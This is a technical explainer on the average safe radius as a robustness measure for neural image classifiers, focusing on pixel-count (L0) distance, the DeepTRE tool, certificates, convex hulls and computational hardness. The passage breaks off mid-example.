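# Average safe radius as a measure of neural network robustness, under pixel-count and other distances

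## The safe radius and its average over a test set

The average safe radius measures the robustness of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It is how much the pictures in a test set can change, on average, before the classifier's label for them changes. The measure comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that are close to a given input, sometimes so close that a person sees no difference, but that the classifier labels differently. Neural networks are prone to such errors, so anyone who wants to use one in a safety-critical system has reason to find out how prone it is.

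Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the average safe radius in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* and called it "global robustness". Their tool, DeepTRE, computes lower and upper bounds on it for many images at once. They published a revised paper in 2019 at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They measured change by the L0 distance, which counts the pixels in which two images differ. The definition works equally well with the L2 distance, the Euclidean length of the change, or the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single value.

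"Average safe radius" is a clearer name for this measure than "global robustness". Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found no agreed definition of global robustness, and several of the definitions they collected are requirements on every possible input, not averages over a test set.

### The radius of a single image

A classifier of this kind receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a confidence score for each label. It predicts the label with the highest score. For example, a classifier might label images "light" or "dark", where the score for "light" is the image's average brightness and the score for "dark" is one minus that average. An image of four grey pixels, each with brightness 0.9, scores 0.9 for "light" and 0.1 for "dark", so the classifier predicts "light".

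Suppose an attacker may change one pixel. The most damaging change is to turn it black, which lowers the average to 0.675. The label stays "light", so no single-pixel change can alter it. Turning two pixels black lowers the average to 0.45 and changes the label to "dark". The image's nearest adversarial distance, the smallest distance at which some change alters the label, is therefore 2. Its safe radius, the largest distance within which no change alters the label, is 1.

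One successful attack on two pixels shows that the nearest adversarial distance is at most 2. Showing that the safe radius is at least 1 requires proving that setting any one pixel to any value leaves the classification unchanged. This takes one line of arithmetic for this toy classifier but is the hard part for a real network.

### Open and closed balls

Ruan and colleagues define the safe radius using a ball around the image, which is the set of all inputs within some distance d of it. A ball is safe if the network gives every input in it the same label as the image at its centre, and the maximum safe radius is the radius of the largest safe ball. In their 2018 preprint, they used an open ball, which contains only inputs at a distance strictly less than d. They switched to a closed ball in the IJCAI conference paper, so inputs at exactly distance d are also included.

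For L2 or L-infinity the switch hardly matters. In the four-pixel example an attacker who may darken every pixel has to lower each by 0.4 to bring the two scores level, and any further darkening flips the label. The limiting radius under L-infinity is 0.4 whether or not the edge belongs to the ball. Pixel counts, however, jump from one whole number to the next. An open ball of radius 2 contains only images with zero or one changed pixel, so it is safe, and the open-ball radius of the example is 2. The closed ball of radius 2 contains the successful attack. The largest whole number whose closed ball is safe is 1. (The restriction to whole numbers is necessary. The IJCAI definition allows d to be any real number, and a closed ball of radius 1.9 contains exactly the same images as one of radius 1.)

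Under L0, the open-ball safe radius is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the closed-ball safe radius is one less. Neither version of the paper uses one convention throughout. The preprint defines the ball as open, but its algorithm and its guarantee for lower bounds both fit a closed ball. The algorithm sets the safe radius to t − 1 when it first finds an adversarial example with t changed pixels, and the guarantee covers all changes of at most the stated number of pixels. The IJCAI paper defines the ball as closed, and its abstract describes global robustness as the expected maximal safe radius, but the formula in the body averages the distances to the nearest label change.

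An offset of one matters because typical radii are small. Ruan and colleagues show well-trained networks that fail after changes to between one and three pixels, so one pixel is a large part of the result. The least confusing usage is to keep "safe radius" for the closed-ball meaning, which is a whole number under L0, and to call that number plus one the "nearest adversarial distance". Comparing two published averages then requires first checking which of these quantities each one reports.

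### From one image to a test set

Ruan and colleagues state the measure for a whole test set as a single optimisation problem. Given a set of images, the problem is to find an altered version of each one that changes the network's label, while keeping the average distance between each original and its altered version as small as possible. When the set has only one image, they call the result local robustness.

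This joint problem splits into separate ones. Each constraint concerns one image and its altered partner, and the average distance is a sum with one term per image, so nothing is gained by a compromise between images. The smallest average is the average of the smallest distances. For N images with nearest adversarial distances D₁, …, D_N, robustness in this sense is

(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N) / N,

and the average safe radius under L0 is the same number minus one, provided every image has some adversarial example. The test images are themselves a sample from the distribution of pictures that the network is meant to handle, so the result also carries sampling error as an estimate for that distribution.

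For real networks the exact radius is often out of reach, and what a tool delivers for image i is a pair of bounds. Say that it has proved the label safe against any change to lᵢ pixels, and has found an attack that changes uᵢ pixels. The safe radius rᵢ then satisfies lᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ uᵢ − 1. Adding these inequalities over all images and dividing by N gives

mean of lᵢ ≤ mean of rᵢ ≤ (mean of uᵢ) − 1.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average is the average of the gaps for the individual images. If a tool computes the exact radius for 999 images and bounds the radius of the thousandth between 1 and 27, the bounds on the average differ by only 0.026. The interval for the average can therefore be narrow even when the intervals for a few images are very wide. Images on which a tool runs out of time can stay in the average, because 0 and the total number of pixels are always valid bounds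 on the radius. Dropping them would give the average for a different and probably easier set.

If the lower bound on one network's average safe radius exceeds the upper bound on another's, the first network has the larger average, even if neither average is known exactly. Ruan and colleagues also conclude in the preprint that the network with the larger average is more robust against L0 attacks. Whether that follows depends on how the radii are spread.

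### The average as a sum of robust fractions

Much of the literature on adversarial examples reports robustness in another form: the fraction of test images that withstand every change up to some fixed size. The two forms are closely related. A whole number r is equal to the count of whole numbers k from 1 to r, so an image with safe radius r contributes a one for each k that its radius reaches and nothing for larger k. If one adds these ones over all images, groups them by k and divides by N, the result is

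mean safe radius = (fraction with r ≥ 1) + (fraction with r ≥ 2) + (fraction with r ≥ 3) + …

This is the tail-sum identity. Verifiers, the programs that prove or refute robustness at a given perturbation size, can use it to bound the average safe radius. A verifier that decides only whether each input's safe radius reaches 1, 2 and so on up to K gives the first K terms of the sum. Because no term is negative, the total of these terms is a lower bound on the average.

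For distances that vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The average radius is then the area under the curve that shows, for each ε, the fraction of images with a radius larger than ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines the complement of this curve, called the margin curve, which gives the probability that an input lies within ε of a point with a different predicted label. The margin curve rises from zero, and the average radius is the area between it and the horizontal line at height one.

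Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compute an area of this type from attacks. They run several algorithms that search for the smallest successful change under L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity, and for each distance they keep the smallest value found for each image. The area under the resulting curve is the mean of those values. Attacks can miss the nearest adversarial example, so this mean is an upper bound on the true mean. Under L0, the offset of one applies again, because the mean is of nearest adversarial distances rather than safe radii. *Adversarial Frontiers* also counts an image as lost from the start if the network misclassifies it, whereas Ruan and colleagues do not.

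### Different networks with the same average

Two networks can have the same average safe radius and still behave very differently. For example, if one network has radii 1, 1, 1 and 9 on four test images and another has 3, 3, 3 and 3, both average 3. By the tail-sum identity, each total is the number of images with radius at least 1, plus the number with radius at least 2, and so on. The first network's total is 4 for the first threshold plus 1 for each threshold from 2 to 9, and the second's is 4 for each threshold from 1 to 3, so both are 12.

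| Pixels changed (k) | Fraction with radius at least k, radii 1, 1, 1, 9 | Fraction with radius at least k, radii 3, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 to 9, for each k | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |

An attacker who can change two pixels defeats the first network on three of the four images and the second on none. An attacker who can change four pixels defeats the second network on all four images, but the first still on only three. If the first network's largest safe radius rose from 9 to 13, its average would be 4, against 3 for the second, even though its other three images would be as fragile as before. Under the preprint's rule, the first network would then count as more robust, which is hard to accept for anyone worried about two-pixel attacks.

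Such crossings also occur in trained networks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, at three L-infinity thresholds. Among four networks with some form of robust training, the one trained on attacked images had the lowest error at 1/255 (38 percent) and the highest at 8/255 (92 percent). The error of a network trained with a different robust loss rose from 43 to 73 percent over the same range. They also proved that for any two disjoint sets of thresholds, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every threshold in one set and the second at every threshold in the other.

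Risse and colleagues directed this criticism at the habit of reporting a single threshold. The average safe radius avoids that problem because it uses no threshold, but it sums over the whole curve and so doesn't show where two curves cross. Summarizing the curve with a few fitted parameters is not an obvious solution either. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn study how robustness varies across individual images. They found that for most adversarially trained networks, the critical ε, the size of change up to which an image's label holds, did not follow a log-normal distribution, so the two parameters of that distribution would describe those networks poorly.

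The formula takes a mean across images, which fits poorly with Ruan and colleagues' remark in the IJCAI paper that global robustness "aims to capture the worst case local robustness" among a set of inputs. Each radius is a worst case for its own image, since it allows for the most damaging change to that image. The worst case among the inputs would be the smallest radius, which is 1 for the first network above and 3 for the second. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list the minimum as a separate statistic, next to the mean and to statistics that depend on a threshold. A user who needs a guarantee for the weakest image in the set needs the minimum, because the average does not provide one.

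### Images that the network gets wrong

The definition does not use an image's true label. A change counts as adversarial if it alters the network's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. If the network classifies a handwritten 3 as an 8 and still does so after any change to nine pixels, the image contributes a radius of 9. A change that corrected the mistake would count as adversarial. Ruan and colleagues describe their formula as a search for altered images that are all misclassified, but this is accurate only for images that the network originally classifies correctly.

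Göpfert and colleagues distinguish the two conventions. Their margin loss compares the label of the changed input with the network's original prediction, so it is zero when ε is zero. Their adversarial loss compares it with the true label, so at ε = 0 it equals the ordinary error rate. Under the second convention, a misclassified image has a nearest adversarial distance of zero because no change is needed. If the image with radius 9 in the 1, 1, 1, 9 example is misclassified, the average is 3 by the network's own predictions and 0.75 if the wrong answer scores zero. Under L0, a score of zero is slightly ambiguous, because a correctly classified image that becomes misclassified after one pixel changes also has safe radius 0. The nearest adversarial distance distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 for the image that was already misclassified and 1 for the other.

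How misclassified images were handled probably made little difference in the original experiments. Ruan and colleagues sampled 5,300 images from the MNIST test set of handwritten digits for a network with 98.73 percent accuracy, and 2,400 for one with 99.16 percent accuracy. They do not mention removing misclassified images, and at those rates the samples would contain about 67 and 20 of them. Even if the 67 had an average radius of 4, they would add only about 0.05 to the mean. The choice could change the result substantially for a network that misclassifies 30 percent of its images.

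An average safe radius is informative only alongside the network's accuracy, whether or not misclassified images are given a radius of zero. A classifier that labels every MNIST image "3" keeps that answer no matter which of the 784 pixels change, so its safe radius is 784 on every image, the highest average possible. If misclassified images count as zero, its average is still about 78 pixels, because roughly a tenth of the images do show a 3. A useful network that fails after a few pixel changes has a far lower average.

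## How counting changed pixels differs from L2 and L-infinity

An average safe radius in pixels measures something different from one in L2, because L0 counts how many pixels change, while L2 and L-infinity depend on how far their values move. Under L0, changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as much as changing one from black to white. A limit on the number of changed pixels therefore favours a few extreme changes, while a limit on L-infinity favours faint changes across the whole image.

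### Why L0 is not a norm

A norm assigns a length to every change, and scaling a change must scale its length by the same factor. Halving every entry of a change halves its L2 length, but L0, the number of changed pixels, stays the same. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the IJCAI paper that L0 is strictly not a norm, although the name "L0 norm" is common. L0 is still a distance, which is all the safe radius requires. It is zero only between identical images, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third image never makes the total smaller.

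L0 distance counts changed pixels, so a network's safe radius on an image can only change by whole pixels. Retraining may therefore make a network slightly more stable on every image without changing its average safe radius.

The jumps are a problem for attacks that follow gradients. To find a nearby adversarial example under L2, an attack can follow the slopes of the distance and the original label's score to minimise both together. This doesn't work with a pixel count, which rises by one when a pixel leaves its original value and then stays flat however far the pixel goes. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Ruan and colleagues give this as the main reason why most research uses other distances. They overstate the contrast a little when they call L1, L2 and L-infinity differentiable, since L1 has a kink wherever a pixel is unchanged and L-infinity has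 one wherever two pixels tie for the largest change. But all three are continuous and have a usable slope almost everywhere.

The network's scores still have gradients, and some L0 attacks use them. One such attack, JSMA, calculates how strongly each input value influences each output, changes one or two pixels, and repeats until the label flips. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while an L0 attacker can move a pixel across its whole range. A pixel with almost no influence at its current value may have a lot at the far end of the range. A guarantee has to account for the full range, which DeepTRE attempts to do with a grid of values for each pixel.

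### A union of boxes

Suppose an attacker may change only pixels 1 and 2 of the four-pixel grey image from the previous section. The images the attacker can reach form a square, with the brightness of pixel 1 along one side and that of pixel 2 along the other. If the attacker may instead change any two pixels, there are six possible pairs, so the L0 ball of radius 2 is a union of six squares that all contain the original image.

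For an image x with n pixels, the ball of radius t is the union of one box for each set S of t pixels:

box for S = all images x′ in [0,1]ⁿ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every pixel i outside S.

The boxes for changes to t pixels also contain every change to fewer than t pixels. An L-infinity ball is a single box, usually narrow in every direction, and an L2 ball is a single round solid. Each box of an L0 ball runs the full length of the input space in t directions and has no thickness in the others. Random noise over the whole image almost never falls inside the L0 ball, so testing a network with it reveals little about the network's L0 robustness.

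The safe radius is at least t exactly when the label is constant on each of these boxes. Many verifiers can check a single box, but the number of boxes grows very quickly with t. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for t = 4, 5 and 6 on MNIST images. The last column below assumes a verifier that checks 1,000 boxes per second.

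| Pixels changed (t) | Number of boxes for 784 pixels | Time at 1,000 boxes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | under 1 second |
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 22 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6 months |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 77 years |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10,000 years |

Going from t to t + 1 pixels multiplies the number of boxes by (784 − t)/(t + 1), which is 156 for the step from four pixels to five. Shapira and colleagues consider box-by-box checking infeasible in practice beyond t = 2. Exact verifiers can handle larger t by checking larger boxes that each contain many of the small ones.

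### What an L2 or L-infinity certificate covers

Many tools issue certificates under L2 or L-infinity. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance, and a large enough one under L2 also rules out few-pixel attacks. If values lie in [0,1], a change to t greyscale pixels has at most t non-zero entries, each no larger than 1. Its L2 length is therefore at most

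√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √t.

For greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 1, an L2 certificate of radius r covers every change to t pixels when r ≥ √t, or r > √t if the certificate excludes points at distance exactly r. Covering every change to four pixels therefore requires a radius of 2. A colour pixel has three values that can each change by 1, so the condition becomes r ≥ √(3t), and four pixels require a radius of about 3.46. Most MNIST images require the full √t because their background is black, and a black pixel can change by 1. In a uniformly mid-grey image, no pixel can change by more than 0.5, so half that radius is enough.

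A network can fail this condition and still withstand few-pixel changes. In the four-pixel example, the shortest L2 change that makes the two scores equal darkens every pixel by 0.4 and has length 0.8. Turning one pixel black is a change of length 0.9, which is too long for any valid L2 certificate to cover, even though no one-pixel change alters the label.

L-infinity certificates don't help to show robustness to changed pixels. To cover an arbitrary change to any one pixel, the certificate's radius must be at least the furthest that any pixel in the image can move, which is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the image has a black or white pixel. A ball of this radius always contains every possible image, so only a network that gives the same answer for all inputs could have such a certificate. The thresholds in common use are much smaller. The largest one that Risse and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10,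 8/255, allows each value to move by about 3 percent of its range.

An L0 certificate doesn't guarantee robustness under L2 or L-infinity either. A proof that covers every change to ten pixels does not cover brightening all 784 pixels of an image by 0.001. That change is tiny under L2 and L-infinity, but its L0 distance is 784.

### Counting pixels and counting colour values

On colour images, the count also depends on whether it covers pixels or individual colour values. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so changing one pixel's colour counts as one change in pixel-wise counting and up to three in value-wise counting.

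*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance by counting pixels, and the earlier exact verifiers Calzone and CoVerD also work with sets of pixels. DeepTRE's unit is less clear, because Ruan and colleagues define L0 as the number of vector components that differ but also equate components with pixels. Their search varies t components at a time, which on a colour image would mean t colour values. The two counts agree on greyscale MNIST, but anyone who compares DeepTRE's figures for colour images with those of the verifiers has to establish which unit applies.

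Let P be an image's nearest adversarial distance in pixels and V the same distance in colour values. Any attack on V values touches at most V pixels, and any attack on P pixels alters at most 3P values, so

P ≤ V ≤ 3P.

The same network can therefore appear up to three times as robust when we count changed colour values instead of changed pixels. Covering arbitrary changes to t pixels takes a certificate for 3t values, so a certificate for two values does not cover even one pixel.

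The unit can also be a word. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, note that their method also applies to text classifiers when an attacker replaces up to t words. Replacing a word counts as one change, though each word corresponds to a list of numbers.

### The convex hull of the L0 ball

L0 is also difficult for fast verifiers because L0 balls, unlike L2 and L-infinity balls, are generally not convex. That is, an L0 ball can contain two points without containing all of the straight line between them. For example, turning pixel 1 of the four-pixel image black gives one image, and turning pixel 2 black instead gives another. Each differs from the original in one pixel, but the image halfway between them differs in two, so it lies outside the L0 ball of radius 1.

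This matters for verifiers that use linear relaxation. They replace the network's nonlinear parts with linear functions that bound them from above and below, and find the minimum or maximum of those functions over the set of possible inputs. A linear function has the same extremes over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, so these verifiers in effect work with the hull.

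Even at t = 1, the smallest box that contains the L0 ball is the whole input space, because any pixel may take any value. Checking this box instead of the ball means checking whether the network gives every possible image the same label.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the hull exactly. For each pixel, let δᵢ be the share of the available room that the change uses up. A pixel at 0.9 has 0.9 of room below it and 0.1 above, so darkening it to 0.45 and brightening it to 0.95 both give δᵢ = 0.5. Their theorem is that the hull of the ball of radius t consists of all images in [0,1]ⁿ with

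δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ t.

For colour images, δᵢ is the largest share among the pixel's three values. The inequality alone describes a stretched L1 ball, and the hull is the part of that ball inside the input space.

For one direction of the proof, a change to t pixels uses at most the full room of each, so the sum is at most t. The other direction uses the corners of the set that the theorem describes. If two pixels had used only part of their room, one could move a little further while the other moved back, so the point would lie in the middle of a line segment in the set and could not be a corner. If just one pixel had used part of its room, the sum would not be a whole number, so it would be below t and that pixel could move either way. Every corner therefore has at most t changed pixels, each at the end of its range, and belongs to the L0 ball. A bounded convex set that includes its edges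 is the hull of its corners, so the whole set lies in the hull of the L0 ball.

The hull also makes the bounds simple to compute. The minimum of a linear function over the ball is its value at the original image minus the t largest reductions that individual pixels can produce. In an example with three inputs and t = 2, the function starts at 3.95 and the inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Subtracting the two largest reductions gives −10.6. The whole input space allows all three reductions, which gives −12, and the stretched L1 ball on its own allows twice the largest, which gives −19.15. In the small network this example comes from, only the hull's bounds were tight enough to prove the desired property.

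Volume is a poor guide to the quality of the bounds here. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the stretched L1 ball has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels. Its bounds are still much worse, because its corners allow a single pixel to move up to t times as far as its range permits. In their experiments, the ball did worse than the whole input space for t above 4.

A proof of robustness over the hull also holds for the L0 ball, but a failed proof doesn't show whether the network is robust on the ball. The proof can fail because the hull also contains images that no t-pixel attacker can produce, such as one in which every pixel has changed slightly, and because the linear bounds on the network lose further precision. On one CIFAR-10 network, no one-pixel change alters the classification of 61 of the first 100 test images, but the hull bounds alone could not prove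 this for any of the 61.

### How hard the radius is to compute

In the preprint, Ruan and colleagues claim that computing the safe radius under L0 is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. No one knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof in their appendix does not show this, because it only counts the network evaluations needed by a grid search that tries 1/ε values for each pixel. Every pixel either keeps its original value or takes one of the grid values, so n pixels require about (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ evaluations. With ε = 0.25, the setting in their MNIST experiments, and 784 pixels, this is 5⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10⁵⁴⁸. This number is only an upper bound on the computation the problem requires, whereas a hardness proof has to rule out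 faster methods. A grid search would take just as long on a 784-pixel version of the average-brightness classifier, whose radius can be found quickly by sorting the pixels by how far each can shift the average and changing them in that order until the label flips. The appendix also contains the claim that L0 is harder than L1 or L2 because grid search needs only (1/ε)ⁿ evaluations for those distances, but this again compares how long one method takes, not how difficult the problems are.

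*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), a paper on explaining automated decisions, studies a problem called "minimum change required". The problem is to decide whether flipping at most k entries of an input made of zeros and ones can change a model's output. For an image of purely black and white pixels, this is the same as deciding whether the nearest adversarial distance is at most k. The paper proves that the problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) for multilayer networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The problem can be solved quickly for single-layer perceptrons and decision trees.

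Vertex cover, a classic NP-complete problem, shows why the safe radius is hard to compute when distance is the number of changed pixels. Given a map of towns and the roads between them, the task is to choose as few towns as possible so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end. To turn this into a network, each town becomes a pixel, and the starting image is black. For each road between towns u and v, the network has a ReLU unit that computes max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ), which is 1 while both pixels are black and 0 once either is white. The network labels the image "covered" if these outputs add up to less than one half, and "uncovered" otherwise. The smallest number of pixels that must change to make the label "covered" is then the size of the smallest cover, so a fast method for computing the safe radius would also solve vertex cover.

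The same construction shows that the problem remains hard when pixels take continuous values, such as shades of grey. If both pixels of a road stay black, its unit outputs a full 1 whatever happens elsewhere, so the changed pixels must include an end of every road. The continuous case is worth checking because almost all existing work on such problems assumes discrete features, as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) observe in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, even approximate answers are hard to compute in several settings.

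All these results are worst-case and rely on k growing with the size of the image. They do not show that any particular digit classifier is hard to analyse. With k fixed at 3, the black-and-white version needs at most one evaluation for each set of up to three pixels, or about 80 million evaluations for MNIST. The average safe radius is at least as hard to compute as a single radius, since a test set can consist of one image.

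### Few-pixel changes as a threat

Whether counting pixels is worth this effort depends on whether real attacks or faults are sparse. Ruan and colleagues note that earlier researchers had changed the labels that several networks gave to CIFAR-10 images and pictures of traffic lights by altering a single pixel. They also argue that an attacker who can query a network but cannot see its gradients will find it easier to change several pixels than nearly all of them. This is less convincing for digital images, because software can alter a thousand pixels as easily as one. Counting pixels makes more sense where something limits how many can go wrong, as with a camera that has a few defective sensor elements.

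Their argument from human perception rests on a study, which they attribute to Papernot and colleagues, in which 349 people viewed images with altered pixels. Nearly all recognised the images when fewer than 5.61 percent of the pixels had changed (44 pixels on MNIST), and 90 percent did when fewer than 14.29 percent had changed (112 pixels). A network that fails after one to three pixels change is far less tolerant. But people can recognise a digit and still notice the change, and a white dot on a black background is obvious. Which pixels change also matters. About 20 well-placed pixels can draw the bar that turns a 1 into a 7, so a network that kept its label through every 44-pixel change would sometimes be wrong.

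In the IJCAI paper, Ruan and colleagues suggest that L0 is a good proxy for physical attacks in which someone puts a sticker on an object such as a street sign and the rest of the image stays the same. A sticker does give arbitrary values to a limited set of pixels, but they form one contiguous patch, usually of many pixels. A 5-by-5 patch on an MNIST image covers 25 pixels, and 1 percent of a 224-by-224 photograph is about 500. A certificate for two or three pixels gives no protection against such patches. An L0 certificate for 25 pixels would protect against every 5-by-5 patch, but on MNIST it would have to hold for about 10⁴⁷ sets of pixels, although the patch has only 576 possible positions.

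A successful few-pixel attack does not always mean that a small patch attack will succeed either. If changing one pixel alters the label, so does changing some patch that contains it, but if the only successful two-pixel attacks use opposite corners of the image, no small patch can reproduce them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore separate patch attacks, which stay within one region, from few-pixel attacks, which can change pixels anywhere but usually change fewer of them.

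The assumption that the rest of the image stays the same is also doubtful for physical attacks. Sensor noise and small shifts in the light alter almost every pixel between two photographs of the same sign, so their L0 distance is close to its maximum even without a sticker. A realistic model of the attack would allow arbitrary values inside a patch and small changes everywhere else. This is consistent with the view of Ruan and colleagues, who expect the various distances to be useful in combination as well as alone.

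## DeepTRE: bounding the radius for many images at once

DeepTRE works in rounds and searches the boxes of the L0 ball directly. It varies each pixel alone in the first round, every pair of pixels in the second, and every set of three in the third. Ruan and colleagues call the number of pixels varied together the subspace dimension, t. For each image, DeepTRE ranks the pixel sets by how much damage they do. The most damaging set determines whether the lower bound on the safe radius can rise to t. Applying several damaging sets together gives an attack, whose size is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

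### Subspace sensitivity

The damage that a pixel set can do is its subspace sensitivity. For an image x₀, let X be the box of all images that agree with x₀ outside the chosen t pixels. Let j be the label that the network gives x₀, and cⱼ its confidence score for that label. The sensitivity is

S(X, x₀, j) = cⱼ(x₀) − (lowest value of cⱼ(x) over all x in X).

If the network labels an image "7" with confidence 0.90, and the worst setting of two particular pixels lowers this to 0.65, the pair has sensitivity 0.25.

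A box contains infinitely many images, so DeepTRE searches a grid for the lowest value. Each of the t pixels takes Δ = 1/ε values, where ε is the grid spacing, and DeepTRE tries all Δᵗ combinations. At ε = 0.25, there are 4 combinations for one pixel, 16 for two and 64 for three.

Ruan and colleagues do not list the four values. Their error analysis assumes that every possible brightness lies within ε/2 of a grid value, and four values can do this only if they are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A grid with the same spacing that included pure black and pure white would need five values.

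The grid can miss the worst point in the box and so understate the sensitivity. The estimate can even be negative if the grid omits the original image and every grid setting raises the network's confidence. The exact sensitivity is never below zero, because the box contains the original image. The effect of a missed minimum on the lower bound depends on how fast the scores can change between grid points.

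For each pixel set, DeepTRE keeps the size of the largest fall and the altered image that caused it. It needs these images for both bounds.

### Putting all the altered images into one batch

DeepTRE first builds the altered images for every original image, pixel set and setting of those pixels, then passes them to the network together instead of running the network on each one separately. This is much faster because a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of inputs at once.

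To keep track of them it uses a tensor, which is an array with any number of indices. A list of numbers has one index and a table has two. DeepTRE's tensor has four, for the pixel position, the grid setting, the original image and the set of pixels that vary. With n pixels per image, p images and k pixel sets, its size is

n × Δᵗ × p × k.

For two four-pixel images, with t = 1 and four grid values, the tensor is 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 and holds 32 altered images.

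A network expects a plain row of images, so DeepTRE unfolds the tensor into a table with one row per pixel and one column per altered image. In the small case the table has 4 rows and 32 columns. The other three indices determine the column. If all of them count from zero, grid setting g of image i and pixel set s goes to column

g × p × k + i × k + s.

Setting 3 of image 1 and pixel set 2 therefore goes to column 3 × 8 + 1 × 4 + 2 = 30. Unfolding moves the pixel values without changing them.

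The network returns a confidence score for each of the table's 32 columns. Folding restores each score's original indices, so the score from column 30 returns to setting 3, image 1, set 2. The folded array has size 4 × 2 × 4, with no pixel index because the network has turned each column of pixels into a single score. DeepTRE takes the minimum over the four grid settings, which leaves a 2 × 4 table with the lowest score for each image and pixel set. Subtracting these from the scores of the unaltered images gives all eight sensitivities.

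Ruan and colleagues write that this computation needs "a single DNN (deep neural network) query", meaning one call to the network with the whole table as input. The network still evaluates every column. In their example, 20 MNIST images at t = 1 give 28 × 28 × 20 = 15,680 searches, each over the brightness of one pixel. With four grid values per search, the single query contains 62,720 evaluations. Batching saves time by running them in parallel.

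### The lower bound

For each image, DeepTRE sorts the pixel sets by sensitivity and checks how the network labels the altered image for the most sensitive set. If the label is unchanged, the lower bound rises to t, and the original image enters the next round with t + 1.

If the label has flipped, the search for this image ends. The attack changes t pixels, and the previous round found no attack with t − 1, so DeepTRE sets the safe radius to t − 1. The altered image is then a nearest adversarial example, which Ruan and colleagues call a "ground-truth" adversarial image. The check needs no new evaluations because the network has already processed the image in the batch.

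DeepTRE thus tests one altered image and draws a conclusion about all the pixel sets. With two labels whose scores add up to 1, this is justified because the label changes when the original label's score falls below one half. If any altered image in the batch has a new label, the one with the largest fall in that score does too. With ten labels, the pixel set that lowers the original label's score most may not be the one that raises another label's score above it, which affects whether the lower bound is proved.

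### The upper bound

DeepTRE finds the upper bound by combining changes. It starts with the altered image of the top-ranked set, adds the changes of the second set, then those of the third, and so on down the ranking. For each original image this gives a sequence of k images, each including all the changes of the one before. DeepTRE passes all the sequences to the network in one further batch and finds the first image in each that has a new label. The number of pixels in which that image differs from the original is an upper bound on the nearest adversarial distance.

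At t = 1, each step of the sequence changes one more pixel. At t = 2, the pairs can overlap. For example, {a, c} followed by {b, c} changes three pixels, and the two pairs may assign different values to c. Ruan and colleagues do not explain which value is used.

Their formula for combining the changes is also flawed. It removes every value on which the accumulated image and the next altered image agree, then merges the rest. If the formula operates on whole images, it removes the pixels that neither has changed. If it operates only on the changes, it cancels any change that both contain, which can happen from t = 2 on. The explanation below the formula makes clear that the result should be the image after the first i changes.

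The procedure is greedy because the ranking measures each set on its own. It takes the next set on the list without checking what that set adds to the changes already made, so some of the accumulated changes may be unnecessary.

DeepTRE removes unnecessary pixel changes from an adversarial image in a step called tightening. It searches for changed pixels that can return to their original values without restoring the original label, and each one lowers the upper bound by one. Ruan and colleagues reuse the batched search for this step. Their formal definition doesn't match the step's purpose, because it fixes the pixels where the original and adversarial images differ and varies those where they agree. Their proofs, however, correctly refer to removing pixels from the attack.

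The procedure needs only a quantity to rank by and a condition to test, and the condition can be something other than a change of label. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Wu and colleagues reuse the optimiser to create test inputs for a network. One of their conditions is that a chosen neuron, inactive on the existing inputs, becomes active.

### An example with four pixels

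Suppose a network has two labels and gives an image scores of 0.70 and 0.30. The margin between the scores is 0.40, and the label flips when changes to the image remove more than that. Four pixels matter. At their most damaging values, a removes 0.25 of the margin, b removes 0.20, c removes 0.12 and d removes 0.06. (Each figure is twice the sensitivity, because whatever the first score loses the second gains, so the ranking is the same either way.)

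The effects add up, except for those of pixels a and b. Together these remove only 0.27 instead of 0.45, perhaps because both break the same pen stroke and the second break has little further effect.

In round t = 1, pixel a is the most damaging. It removes 0.25, which is less than 0.40, so no single pixel flips the label and the lower bound on the safe radius becomes 1.

For the upper bound, DeepTRE applies the pixels in the order a, b, c, d. This reduces the margin by a total of 0.25 after a, 0.27 after b, 0.39 after c and 0.45 after d. The label flips only after d, so the first attack uses four pixels.

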